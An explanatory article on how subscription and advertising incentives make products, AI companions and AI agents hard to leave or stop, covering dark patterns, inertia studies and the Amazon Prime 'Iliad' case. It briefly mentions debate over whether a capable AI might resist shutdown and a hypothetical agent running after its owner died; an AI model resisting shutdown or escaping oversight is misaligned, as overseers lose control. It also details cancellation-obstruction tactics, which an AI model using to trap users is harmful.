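# How commercial pressure makes products, AI companions and AI agents harder to switch off or leave

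## What does it mean to be able to switch off or leave a product?

Exit is any way a user stops using, running or paying for a product. It ranges from closing a chat window to deleting an account that holds years of messages. Exit was hardly discussed for most household goods of the twentieth century. When someone tired of a radio and switched it off, the maker had already been paid.

Subscriptions and advertising made companies' income depend on whether customers keep paying for or using a product after they sign up. Because these companies also design the screens through which customers leave, they can profit from people who stay longer than they want to. Companies track retention, which is the share of users who are still using or paying after a given time, and engagement, which is how much people use the product, measured in minutes, messages or visits. The two can differ, since someone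 who has forgotten about a streaming subscription still counts toward the retention of paying customers but adds nothing to engagement.

### Five kinds of exit

Ruth, an invented customer, pays $20 a month for an AI assistant on her phone. It answers questions, sends her a news summary every morning and can work in her email and calendar. If Ruth says she wants to stop, she could mean any of five things.

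The smallest way to leave a product is to end a session, as Ruth does when she closes the app. This is usually easy because the phone's maker, not the assistant's, provides the gesture that closes an app. The assistant's designers can only affect whether she wants to close it, for instance by having the chatbot answer her goodbye with another question.

The next morning, the news summary still arrives. To stop it, she has to turn off a feature, and the company decides where that setting is and whether it starts on or off. The default is the setting that applies if a user does nothing. Defaults matter because of inertia, which means keeping a product one no longer wants, either through forgetfulness or because leaving takes effort. The same tendency to do nothing can serve good ends. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) gives the example of retirement savings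 plans, where enrolling people by default raises participation.

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined defaults, among other things, in AI companions, which are chatbots sold or used as a friend, partner or confidant. In November 2025 they followed a script to test five popular companion apps, from creating an account to cancelling a subscription. All five had at least one default that made the user lose time, money or privacy. Some, for example, had notifications on from the start or used a paid chat model when a free one was available. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

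Stopping a running process is a newer problem. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to move a family dinner, which means finding another restaurant, cancelling the first one and writing to fourteen relatives. After it has sent six emails, she sees that it has the wrong Saturday. Closing the app doesn't stop the emails, because the assistant is running in a data centre and not on her phone. She needs a stop control, which pauses or halts a running product, feature or AI system.

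In this episode the assistant is working as an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools and accounts, with limited supervision. Definitions vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, counted a product as an agent only if it could work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into steps, change things outside the conversation, and handle loosely worded instructions. It turned some of these criteria into practical tests, such as requiring an agent to use tools at least three times on its own and to have write access to a computer.

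Ruth must be able to find the stop control for such a system in the few seconds that matter, and using it must halt the work itself, not just close the window that shows the work. Whether it halts the work is hard to check from a manual. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rating scheme, not yet validated, that treats the ability to interrupt an agent as an engineering matter separate from how well the agent performs. The scheme rates releases from 0 to 7 "stripes". A release can earn at most two stripes on documentation and code alone. To give it more, assessors must see the safety behaviours in actual runs.

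Even if the assistant stops perfectly, the six emails stay sent and it keeps its access to Ruth's mailbox. This access is a standing permission, which is access or authority that an agent keeps until the user withdraws it. Staufer and colleagues point out that agents that work through a web browser can run in the background and start when an event triggers them. Stopping one task therefore does not necessarily prevent the agent from starting another later.

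Annoyed, Ruth deletes the app. At the end of the month the company charges her another $20, because removing software from a phone does not cancel a payment. She had signed up on terms known as a negative option, under which silence counts as consent and charges continue until the customer cancels. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces federal consumer protection law, describes four types in a March notice, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026):

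- In a prenotification plan, such as a product-of-the-month club, the seller announces each item and then ships it and charges for it unless the customer declines.
- In a continuity plan, the customer agrees in advance to regular deliveries, of bottled water for example, and gets them until cancelling.
- With automatic renewal, the seller extends a subscription each time it runs out.
- In a free-to-pay offer, a free trial turns into a paid subscription by itself. A variant starts with a small fee.

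Ruth's subscription began with a free week and has renewed automatically ever since, so it combines two of these. The FTC acknowledges that such offers can substantially benefit both buyers and sellers, and few people would want to sign up for their phone service again every month. The offers become harmful when the seller hides the terms, charges without consent or makes cancelling difficult. Cancellation friction is the time, steps, confusion or pressure a user must get through to end a subscription. Rauh and colleagues found that the companies behind four of the five companion apps had not made clear how to unsubscribe.

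Once Ruth cancels, the charges stop, but the company moves her to its free plan and keeps two years of her conversations, her saved preferences and, unless she removes it, the link to her mailbox. To get rid of these she has to close her account, and if she wants to continue with another assistant, she must export her data first. The exported file may not work with any rival assistant. Leaving some products also means losing unspent virtual currency. All five companion apps used one, and Rauh and colleagues note that the "loose change" stuck in an app gives people a reason to stay and spend it.

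Even deleting an account, the most complete way to leave, does not always cancel a subscription. If Ruth subscribed through her phone's app store, the store may keep billing her after she deletes her account with the assistant's maker.

A company can make one of these exits easy and another hard, so a good cancel button is little evidence that the other exits are easy. Rauh and colleagues faulted all of the five companion apps except Nomi for unclear unsubscribing. But they recorded 22 dark patterns in how Nomi presented choices, compared with 20 in Linky. Most of Nomi's involved lopsided presentation, such as a large button to subscribe and a small X to decline.

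### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices that serve the seller and that they would not otherwise make. The name comes from Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer. In a blog post titled *Dark Patterns*, Brignull (2010) asked other designers for examples from above-board companies rather than outright scams, which he thought clumsy and easy to spot. He attributed ordinary bad design to laziness or mistakes, but wrote that dark patterns were made by people who paid great attention to detail and understood psychology. His first list included airlines that added insurance to a customer's basket unasked, and mailing lists that made people log in with a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe, so the idea covered obstructed exit from the beginning.

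He founded the website Deceptive Patterns to collect them in the same year. Its profile of him, *Dr Harry Brignull*, lists laws and regulations that have since referred to concepts first documented on the site, including the European Union's Digital Services Act and the California Privacy Rights Act.

Agreeing on what the term meant proved harder. Mathur and colleagues compared 19 definitions from academic papers, legislation and regulators' reports. Eight of them referred to the designer's intent. Ten said nothing about who benefits or who suffers. Several made deception part of the definition, although many of the standard examples deceive nobody: a company that takes subscriptions online and cancellations only by telephone may say so quite openly. Mathur and colleagues sorted the examples by six attributes instead, and two of these describe most obstacles to leaving. A design is restrictive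 if it removes a choice that users should have, as when there is no way to cancel online. It is asymmetric if it puts more work on the choice that helps the user, as when the cancel option sits several clicks deep while the upgrade button is on the front page. (The other four are covert, deceptive, information hiding and disparate treatment, the last for designs that disadvantage one group of users.)

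They also set out several ways of saying what is wrong with dark patterns. Researchers have relied most on the one about individual welfare, which defines a dark pattern as an interface that alters the choices users face so that the designer gains and the users lose. Rauh and colleagues adopt a version of this and add that the designer's intent does not matter. That is sensible for anyone studying a product from outside, who can see a hidden button but not why it was hidden. A team can also create a dark pattern without intending to, by testing many versions of a page and keeping whichever loses the fewest subscribers.

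The drawback of the welfare definition is that people disagree about welfare. The boundary between manipulation and pushy marketing is blurred in places, but perhaps less than some critics imply when they dismiss the whole field as academic fuss over what shops have always done. In the companion study, pairs of researchers annotated each app separately and then compared notes. They still disagreed on 8 out of 100 instances of manipulated choice, mostly about when a push to use or buy more becomes manipulative.

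Some friction is also in the user's interest. A screen that asks Ruth whether she really wants to delete two years of conversations protects her from deleting them by accident. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word "sludge" for friction that is excessive or unjustified. A single confirmation screen would not normally count as sludge, but six screens that each offer a new discount probably would.

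### Why exit matters

Being able to leave a product matters, most obviously because people who can't leave keep losing money or time. The FTC receives thousands of complaints a year about negative options, many from people paying for things they never meant to order or no longer want.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave a broader reason in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the source of the term "exit" in this sense. When a firm's product gets worse, its customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A seller takes complaints seriously when customers can leave, but it also receives fewer of them, because some of the people who would have complained have gone. Loyalty makes customers slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work. Hirschman thought a firm did best with a mixture of alert customers, whose departure warns it that something is wrong,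 and inert ones, whose money keeps it going while it fixes the problem. If the seller makes it hard for the alert customers to leave, the warning comes late or not at all, and the seller can keep making money from a poor product.

AI agents add another reason people need to be able to switch a product off, one that has less to do with markets. Staufer and colleagues observe that chatbots mostly cause harm when a person acts on what they produce, while an agent can cause harm directly. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot has time to ignore it, but Ruth has only until the next email goes out to stop her assistant from writing to the wrong people about the wrong Saturday. With a bank transfer or a deleted folder, a delay could do much more harm.

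### A user's stop control and a developer's off switch

Ruth's stop button halts her task, but the AI model behind the assistant keeps running for everyone else. The developer has the power to shut down the model for all users at once, and a government may be able to order it to do so. Much of the public argument about "switching off AI" is about this larger power, including whether a very capable system might resist being shut down.

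A developer or government considering whether to shut down a model may be unwilling or technically unable to do it. Ruth faces a different problem when she wants to stop her assistant, because someone else has decided how visible the button is and what it does. Pressure to retain users directly affects that decision.

A developer can even switch off features that users want to keep. Replika, a companion app, once removed erotic role-play, and many users were distressed to lose a feature they had not chosen to give up. Rauh and colleagues cite the episode as a sign of how much leverage such companies have over attached users.

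Sometimes there may be no user left to switch an agent off. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns money, pays for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. The paper suggests that if the agent does damage, a court might seize its funds or "arrest" its software, much as maritime law allows the arrest of a ship whose owner is out of reach. Ruth can still act from her phone, but how fast she can stop the emails depends on what controls the developer put on the screen and whether they reach the task running in the data centre.

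## Why can a company earn more when leaving is hard?

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and each month there is a 10% chance that the customer stops valuing it. On average, this takes 10 months to happen, so a customer who pays attention and cancels straight away makes an average of 10 payments, or $200 in total.

Now suppose that the product is the same, but a customer who no longer wants the subscription has only a 10% chance of noticing it before each payment. The chance that a first unwanted payment goes through is 90%, a second 81%, a third about 73%, and so on. These chances add up to 9, so the company collects an average of nine unwanted payments, or $180, on top of the $200. Its total is $380, nearly double what it was before.

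If *a* is the chance of noticing, the average customer makes (1 − *a*)/*a* unwanted payments. That is one payment when *a* is 50%, four at 20%, nine at 10% and nineteen at 5%, so the same drop in *a* earns the company more when customers are already inattentive. Cutting *a* from 10% to 5% brings in ten more payments, worth $200. To earn the same $200 by improving the product, the company would have to cut the rate at which customers lose interest from 10% a month to 5%, which would probably cost far more than leaving out a reminder email.

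The arithmetic is the same for a customer who remembers the subscription every month but gives up on the cancellation page nine times out of ten. Most of the extra money is profit, because someone who has stopped using a product costs little to serve.

The example leaves out people who foresee this and never sign up. But the company could lose 47% of its new customers this way and still collect as much as it would from the full number of attentive customers.

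### What replacement cards reveal

Inertia is hard to measure because a person who keeps paying may simply like the product. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) addresses this problem by studying what happens when subscribers replace their payment cards. When a credit or debit card expires or its owner loses it, the new card has a new expiry date and security code, which the customer typically has to give to every company that charges the card. A subscriber who does nothing then loses the subscription instead of keeping it. The product and its price are the same as the month before, so a jump in cancellations suggests that some subscribers had been paying for something they didn't want, or didn't want enough to type in a card number.

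Einav and colleagues studied ten big subscription services using data from a large US card network, covering August 2017 to December 2021. The services, which the data agreement required them to call A to J, included entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. The final sample had about 635,000 subscriptions, all paid from accounts that got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement. The drop is spread over two months because the data did not show exactly when the card was replaced. It was about as large 6 months into a subscription as at 12 or 18 months, so it is hard to attribute to a particular stage of the subscription.

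It is unlikely that many people had just moved their subscriptions to another card. Einav and colleagues found that spending on petrol and groceries recovered completely, which suggests that customers had not abandoned the account in general. However, they could not link the different accounts a person holds, so they could not rule out some switching.

A customer might fail to cancel because she hasn't noticed the payments, or because she has noticed them but finds cancelling too much bother. The card data fit both explanations, so Einav and colleagues built a model of each. In both models, the net benefit of the service (what it is worth to the customer that month, minus the price) drifts up and down over time.

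- In the inattention model, the customer thinks about the subscription in any given month only with a certain probability. If she does, she cancels when the net benefit is below zero. A new card makes everyone think about it.
- In the switching-cost model, customers think about it every month, but cancelling takes effort, which the model treats as a sum of money. They stay until the net benefit has fallen below zero by more than that sum. When a new card arrives, it is renewing that takes the effort.

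They fitted each model to each service separately. In the inattention model, the average chance of paying attention in a given month was 18%. The chance was 50% for service G and under 5% for service I, so the 10% in the example above is below average but not extreme. They then simulated ten years of payments with and without inertia.

| | Inattention model | Switching-cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue from inertia, average of ten services | 87% | 120% |
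| Service with the smallest effect | 14% | 17% |
| Service with the largest effect | 230% | 259% |
| Cut in the extra revenue if customers had to make an active choice every six months | 45% | 48% |

Friction roughly doubles revenue on average, but the effect varies widely between businesses. Customers of service G stay for 23.8 months and would stay for 20.4 if they were fully attentive. For service B, the figures are 14.2 and 3.9 months, so about 70% of its revenue comes from inertia.

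The two models give similar totals but imply different remedies. An easy cancel button helps someone who dreads the phone call, but someone who has forgotten a subscription needs a reminder first. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger force, though they call the evidence circumstantial. Some of the switching costs needed to fit the data are implausibly large, and in a survey they cite, nearly 90% of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

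Ending subscriptions every six months unless customers choose to renew would help with both problems. It would also create some work for customers who are happy with the service, and Einav and colleagues doubt that asking every month would be worth it.

Inertia raised revenue considerably more from the 1.4% of customers who had ever used their card for a cash advance than from other customers. Cash advances are an expensive way to borrow, and economists treat their use as a sign of low financial sophistication.

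The doubling is probably an overestimate of companies' overall gain. Einav and colleagues assumed that customers who cancel never return, but about 20% of the accounts that dropped a service for two months or more resumed it within the 25 months studied. More importantly, they treated the initial set of subscribers as fixed. If people foresee their own inertia, some will not subscribe.

### Do customers see it coming?

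In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) used front-desk attendance records to track 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Members could buy a ten-visit pass for $100 or pay a flat monthly fee of over $70 for unlimited visits. In their first six months, those who chose the flat fee without an employer subsidy went about 4.3 times a month and paid more than $17 a visit. Eighty percent of them would have saved money with passes.

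Members were also slow to leave. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, which cost the member $187. To cancel, members had to write a letter or go to the club in person. DellaVigna and Malmendier estimated that the time this took was worth less than $15 for any member.

The clubs also sold an annual contract, which expired after 12 months unless the member signed up again. Monthly members paid more per month for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to still be enrolled after a year, even though the keener gym-goers tended to choose the annual contract. Over a whole membership, the average monthly member spent $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes. Annual members spent about what passes would have cost, partly because they paid less per month and partly, according to DellaVigna and Malmendier,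 because their contracts expired automatically.

"Paying Not to Go to the Gym" favours overconfidence as the explanation. In a survey at a shopping mall, 48 gym users expected to go an average of 9.5 times the next month, while average attendance at the clubs studied was 4.2. The sample is tiny, and the people surveyed were not the ones whose attendance was measured. Still, a flat fee makes sense to someone who expects to go nine times a month, and someone who expects to cancel promptly has no reason to fear automatic renewal.

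The gym data included only people who had already signed up, so it couldn't show who stays away. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) studied people before they decided whether to sign up. In the summer of 2018, a large European newspaper showed randomly varied trial offers to about 1.4 million readers who had run into its paywall. Some trials turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost either nothing or €0.99. After the trial, a subscription cost everyone €19.99 a month for two months, then €34.99 a month.

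Readers who saw the auto-renewing offer were 35% less likely to take out any subscription to the newspaper during the trial period. The offer put off about as many people as raising the trial price by €4 would have. Over the trial and the following 20 months combined, 23% fewer people in the auto-renewal group subscribed at any point.

The people who did take the auto-renewing offer failed to cancel at about the rate one would expect from the card data. Miller and colleagues estimate that an inert subscriber who wanted to cancel had an 85% chance of failing to do so in any given month. In the one comparison with detailed browsing data, more than half of those still subscribed after an auto-renewing trial did not open the newspaper's site in the next two weeks, though that group had only 85 people.

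Miller and colleagues also used a model to estimate how many inert readers knew they were inert. In their main version, 46% of readers were inert, and about 92% of those knew it. In other versions, the share who knew was as low as 83%. These estimates suggest that most people who forget to cancel know this about themselves, and so avoid offers that depend on forgetting.

Cumulative revenue was higher under auto-renewal throughout, by about 2.5 cents for every reader who saw an offer, but by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The average reader in the experiment brought in 29 cents, so the gain was less than a tenth. The doubling that Einav and colleagues report comes from other products in another country, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, the difference between them suggests how much of the gain can disappear once the people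 who stay away from auto-renewal offers are included.

Miller and colleagues conclude that auto-cancelling contracts may serve the newspaper better in the long run because they bring in more subscribers. This is plausible, but their revenue figures show only that readers' foresight reduced the gain from auto-renewal, not that it produced a loss.

The company might not notice the readers it loses to auto-renewal, because people who never take the trial don't appear in its customer database. Among readers who did take it, the share who stayed as paying subscribers for at least a month was 1,200% higher with auto-renewal. A manager who looked only at trial customers would think the offer was a great success.

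### When reputation and competition work

The newspaper gave its readers a fair chance to protect themselves. It told them the terms and how to cancel before they signed up, it was a well-known paper with a reputation, and anyone wary of the trial could buy a day pass for €2. A seller that hides the renewal term in small print avoids the pressure the newspaper faced from readers who could anticipate the renewal.

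Customers' foresight can affect how a company designs an offer as well as how many people take it. *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025) is a theoretical paper about customers who know that their attention is limited. In its model, a longer trial gives customers more time to lose track of the deadline, but they know this and find the offer less attractive. The seller therefore has a reason to keep the trial short, which it would not have if customers expected to remember everything.

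The prospect of customers returning should also discourage companies from making it hard to leave. If one in five people who drop a subscription come back within about two years, a company that makes leaving miserable risks losing future income. How much it risks is unclear, because the card data don't show whether customers who struggled to leave were less likely to return.

Competition may not make it easier to leave. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) uses the example of a hotel to explain why a rival may not win customers by exposing the trap and promising easy cancellation.

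Suppose a hotel spends $100 to supply a room. Guests don't think about parking, phone calls and room service when they book, but end up spending $20 on these extras, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. Competition for guests pushes the room price down to $80, so the hotel just covers its costs. An honest rival then offers rooms at $100 with free extras and warns everybody about the first hotel's charges. Guests believe the warning but keep booking the $80 room. They avoid the charges by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi, an inconvenience equivalent to losing $10. This makes their stay equivalent to spending $90, which is still better than paying the rival $100. The rival therefore gains no customers by warning them, a problem Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

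Subscriptions with cheap trials fit the pattern quite well. Forgetful customers' payments subsidise the trial, and a customer who understands the scheme can take the trial and set an alarm to cancel. But the pattern depends on the trap being easy to avoid. If cancelling takes an hour on the phone even for someone who remembers, the alarm helps less and an honest rival looks more attractive. By this logic, competition should discourage companies from obstructing cancellation more than from relying on forgetfulness, as long as customers hear about the obstruction before they sign up.

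In the hotel example, the company makes no extra profit because all of the $20 goes into cheaper rooms, so the careless guests are in effect paying for the careful ones. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) examines what happens when sellers can't cut the up-front price far enough to give that money back to customers. A free trial is a natural limit, because a company that paid people to start would attract crowds who only wanted the payment.

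In an invented example of this argument, signing up is free, customers overlook $20 in later charges, and each customer costs $10 to serve. The product is worth $14 to each customer. If no company discloses the charges, each makes $10 per customer. A company that discloses them can win the entire market, but informed customers will pay no more than $14 in total, so it makes only $4 on each.

If there are two equal companies, each earns more by staying silent and keeping half the market at $10 a customer than by exposing the deception and winning the whole market at $4, so neither exposes it. With three companies, a third of the market at $10 is worth less than the whole market at $4, so one of them has reason to expose the deception, and it ends. But if the product is worth only $8 to customers, less than it costs to supply, an honest company could not sell it at a profit. Then no company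 exposes the deception, no matter how many there are.

Competition is therefore weakest among sellers of the worst products. Heidhues and colleagues show that a better alternative can make things worse, because informed customers switch to it and leave the sellers of the bad product with uninformed customers and no reason to inform them. Gamp and Krähmer (2022), in *Competition in search markets with naive consumers*, model a market where some buyers misjudge quality, and find that the share of good products falls towards zero as searching gets easier.

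These theoretical results rest on strong assumptions, though not all of them favour a pessimistic conclusion. For example, Heidhues and colleagues assume that a single company can inform every customer in the market for free, which is far easier than any real advertising campaign. They apply their theory to mutual funds and credit cards. Whether it also describes the market for apps depends on how many app subscriptions are worth less to their buyers than they cost to provide. That may be true of quite a few subscriptions that people have forgotten about.

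A long relationship with a company can also work against the customer. Johnen (2020), in *Dynamic competition in deceptive markets*, points out that a company learns from usage which of its customers make mistakes, while its rivals do not. This private knowledge is valuable and weakens competition even when the products are identical. In a related exercise, Miller and colleagues used the newspaper's data to simulate which readers should get which offer, and found little to gain from targeting naive readers in particular. But they used only browsing data from before the offer, and a company that has seen a customer ignore a service for a year knows much more.

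### How the way of charging changes the incentive

Ruth, the invented customer with the AI assistant, pays a flat $20 a month. If answering her questions costs the company $6 a month in computing, it keeps $14 while she uses the assistant and the full $20 if she forgets about it but keeps paying. The company therefore gains when cancelling is hard, but not directly from an extra hour of use.

A company that charges a flat fee still gains indirectly from use, because people who use a product are more likely to choose to keep it. In the newspaper experiment, readers who renewed after a two-week auto-cancelling trial had viewed about 38 pages during the trial, against 23 for those who let it lapse. The company can therefore keep customers who find the product useful and customers who have forgotten they subscribe. An email about new features might only remind customers between these two groups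 to cancel.

An app funded by advertising earns nothing from people who have forgotten they have an account, however hard the account is to close, because they see no adverts. It earns more the longer people use it, so the company has most to gain from delaying the end of a session and from bringing people back with notifications. The newspaper sold both subscriptions and adverts, and automatic renewal increased its subscription revenue but left it with fewer subscribers. Miller and colleagues note that this could reduce advertising income, though they did not measure that effect.

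When customers pay per use, those who stop using the product stop paying. Gym users with a ten-visit pass who stayed at home lost at most the visits left on it. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated that, even counting these unused visits, the passes would have cost flat-fee members $10.91 a visit, well below the $17 they were paying. People seem to find the passes appealing when they are realistic about how often they will go. When asked to suppose that they would go five times a month, 30 of the 48 people in the mall preferred the passes.

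Charging per use has its own problems. The seller earns more from every extra use, even when it does the customer no good. If customers buy uses in advance, the seller can still profit when they forget about them, as with leftover virtual currency in companion apps. Customers who stop monitoring a product also keep paying if it keeps running, as an AI agent working in the background may.

How a company charges therefore gives some idea of which exits to check. An app funded by advertising loses little by offering a one-tap button for deleting an account, since most people who press it had already stopped looking at the adverts. A flat-fee company that offered the same button would lose nine payments from every customer like the one in the first example.

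## How do companies make cancelling hard, and how much does it matter?

When a customer tries to cancel, a company stands to lose every later payment, including payments the customer would have made only through inertia. The best-documented example of how a company can respond is Amazon Prime, a membership that includes free delivery and video streaming and costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year. The FTC's 2023 lawsuit against Amazon revealed how the cancellation pages worked and what some of Amazon's staff thought of them.

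### The Iliad flow

From 2016 until about April 2023, Americans who wanted to cancel Amazon Prime online had to go through a series of pages that the company called "Iliad", the title of Homer's poem about the long Trojan War. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the process page by page.

Customers first had to find it. On Amazon's home page, they opened the "Account & Lists" menu and chose the eleventh item in the third column, which took them to a page called Prime Central. There, a "Manage Membership" button opened a menu whose last item was "End Membership". Clicking it did not end the membership. It opened the first of three more pages:

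1. The first page invited customers to look back at their "journey with Prime" and showed which services they had used, with links to start shopping, watching or listening. Below were three buttons: "Remind Me Later", "Continue to Cancel" and "Keep My Benefits". Only the middle one led onward.
2. The second page offered other ways to pay, such as an annual plan and discounts for students and people on government assistance. A warning icon accompanied a message about what they would lose by cancelling. The same three choices followed.
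3. The third page had five buttons. Customers could ask for a reminder, keep the membership, pause it, end it on the next billing date or, at the very bottom, end it now.

The shortest way to cancel Amazon Prime took six clicks, while joining took one or two. On a phone, cancelling took at least eight clicks across eight pages. People who had joined through Amazon's Fire TV could not cancel there and had to use the website or contact customer service.

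The FTC treats only the "End Now" button as an immediate cancellation. This is accurate but a little harsh, because "End on [date]" also stopped future charges. Customers who chose that option did, however, give up the partial refund that came with "End Now".

### What Amazon's staff knew

According to the FTC, Amazon measured the cancellation flow's success by the number of cancellations it prevented. The public complaint redacts the share of people who entered the flow in 2020 without cancelling, and how many of those people used no Prime services for the next 30 days.

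In December 2020, a group of Amazon employees who wanted clearer designs told executives that customers had trouble finding the cancellation flow. Some customers also left it too early because they thought they had already cancelled. The following year, Prime staff asked in a memo, "How easy should we make it to cancel Prime?" and raised the possibility of one-click cancellation for everyone. The FTC alleges that the two executives responsible, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, made no changes in response. Amazon decided to change the flow around May 2021, less than two months after the FTC formally demanded information about it. Customers in the European Union got a two-click version in July 2022, but Americans had to wait until April 2023.

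Most of the internal documents in the complaint are about joining Prime, not leaving it. In September 2020, for example, Amazon made its sign-up pages clearer by showing the price outside the small print and turning the link for declining into a button. Subscriptions fell, and Amazon reversed the changes. The FTC chose passages that helped its case, but they show employees repeatedly warning about a problem and executives weighing it against the number of subscribers.

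No court decided whether Iliad, Amazon's process for cancelling Prime, broke the law. *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit* (Morton, 2025) reports that on 17 September 2025 Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had acted illegally by collecting billing details before showing customers all of Prime's terms. He left the claim about cancellation to a jury. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules*, he saw a genuine dispute about whether a reasonable consumer would find Iliad simple.

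Amazon settled eight days later for $2.5 billion: a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, states that Amazon neither admits nor denies the FTC's allegations, except where the order specifically states otherwise. Amazon must let customers cancel through the same medium they used to join, by a method that is not "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming".

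The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people. The refund money comes to about $43 for each of them, or slightly less than three months of Prime. The order originally capped refunds at $51 a person. *Amazon Prime Settlement Deadline Passed* (Levine, 2026) reports that a revised order raised the cap to $200 and made all remaining payments automatic from 1 October 2026.

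Amazon told Smith (2025) that it had always followed the law and worked hard to make joining and cancelling clear. California Insider reports that Amazon also said the settlement largely required what the company had already been doing for several years. That may be true of its more recent pages, but the refunds cover June 2019 to June 2025, and Iliad was in use for most of that time.

### Six ways to obstruct cancellation

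Newspapers use many of the same devices. Sheil, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Staying at the Roach Motel*, took out subscriptions to news sites and recorded their screens as they cancelled. The title is an old name for services that are easy to enter and hard to leave. Their recordings and the US government's lawsuits show six common devices:

- Companies hide the way out. Amazon put it deep in a menu, and the German news site The Pioneer used an underlined link that was much less noticeable than a button.
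- They switch channels, so that a customer who joined online has to cancel by telephone. The Wall Street Journal required subscribers in Texas and Britain to call.
- They add questions and offers. Leaving Bloomberg took ten clicks and a conversation with a chatbot, which offered discounts before letting the customer confirm. A compulsory survey followed.
- They make the wrong button easy to press. The Financial Times showed departing customers a page with an annual plan already selected. A button marked "Confirm change" bought the plan, while the button to cancel was at the bottom of the page.
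- They use guilt. The German news site WELTplus wrote to a departing subscriber that her decision was "a mistake". That email came after she had cancelled, so it could only try to win her back.
- They charge a fee for leaving early.

The last of these was central to a case against Adobe, which makes Photoshop. The US Justice Department sued the company in June 2024 after a referral from the FTC. It alleged that Adobe steered customers towards an annual plan with monthly payments without clearly telling them that leaving in the first year would cost half of the remaining payments. On a plan costing $60 a month, a customer who left after four months would owe $240. Adobe denied wrongdoing and agreed in March 2026 to pay $75 million and provide $75 million worth of free services. An early-termination fee can be a fair exchange for a lower price, but only if customers know about it when they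 choose the plan.

The case against Uber is mostly about how many steps it takes to cancel. In April 2025 the FTC sued over Uber One, a subscription that gives discounts on rides and deliveries. It alleged that Uber had charged some people without their consent and that cancelling could take as many as 23 screens and 32 actions. Uber denied this and said most people could now cancel in its app in 20 seconds or less. More than twenty states joined the lawsuit in December 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the allegations were true.

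### How common is it?

Lawsuits tend to target the worst cases, so they don't show what is normal. In early 2024, 27 consumer authorities from 26 countries jointly checked 642 subscription websites and apps. They found at least one possible dark pattern on about 76% of them and more than one on about 67%. Among the sellers that used automatic renewal, 81% gave customers no way to turn it off while signing up.

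These figures cover the whole process of subscribing, including how sellers display prices and collect personal data, so they don't mean that three-quarters of subscriptions are hard to cancel. The authorities did not judge whether the designs were illegal.

Sheil and colleagues studied cancellation more directly by posing as customers in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Texas and California in January and February 2023. They completed 67 subscriptions to 34 news sites and cancelled them all. The table shows the results for customers who subscribed to sites in their own country.

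| Customer's location | Sites | Average clicks to join | Average clicks to cancel online | Sites with an exit survey | Sites that required a phone call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 9 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 8 | 1 |
| Britain | 8 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 5 | 1 |
| Texas | 9 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 9 | 1 |
| California | 9 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 8 | 0 |

Of the 67 subscriptions, including those to foreign sites, the researchers could cancel 63 online. The other four required phone calls. Three of the calls lasted about three minutes each, and the fourth took more than ten, mostly on hold.

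On average, cancelling took only one to three more clicks than joining, which is a minor inconvenience. But the number of clicks is a crude measure. It leaves out phone calls and the time spent looking for the right page, and a single mistaken click can leave a customer with an annual plan. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and cancelled every subscription within a month. Someone who signed up two years ago and has forgotten which email address they used would probably find it harder.

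The Wall Street Journal required Texans to cancel by phone even though it already had an online process for Californians, whose state law required one. Its owner also publishes Barron's, which Texans could cancel online.

Sheil and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the differences between countries to their laws, because the markets differ in other ways. They studied well-known newspapers, which may behave better than obscure companies because more people are watching them.

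### How strongly do these designs affect people?

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) told participants they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, and varied how much work it took to decline. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers charged no one and explained the deception afterwards.

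Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy regulator. In the control group, which could decline easily, 11% accepted the plan, compared with 26% of those shown mild dark patterns and 42% of those shown aggressive ones. Some participants abandoned the experiment partway through. Counting them as having declined gives 11%, 25% and 37%.

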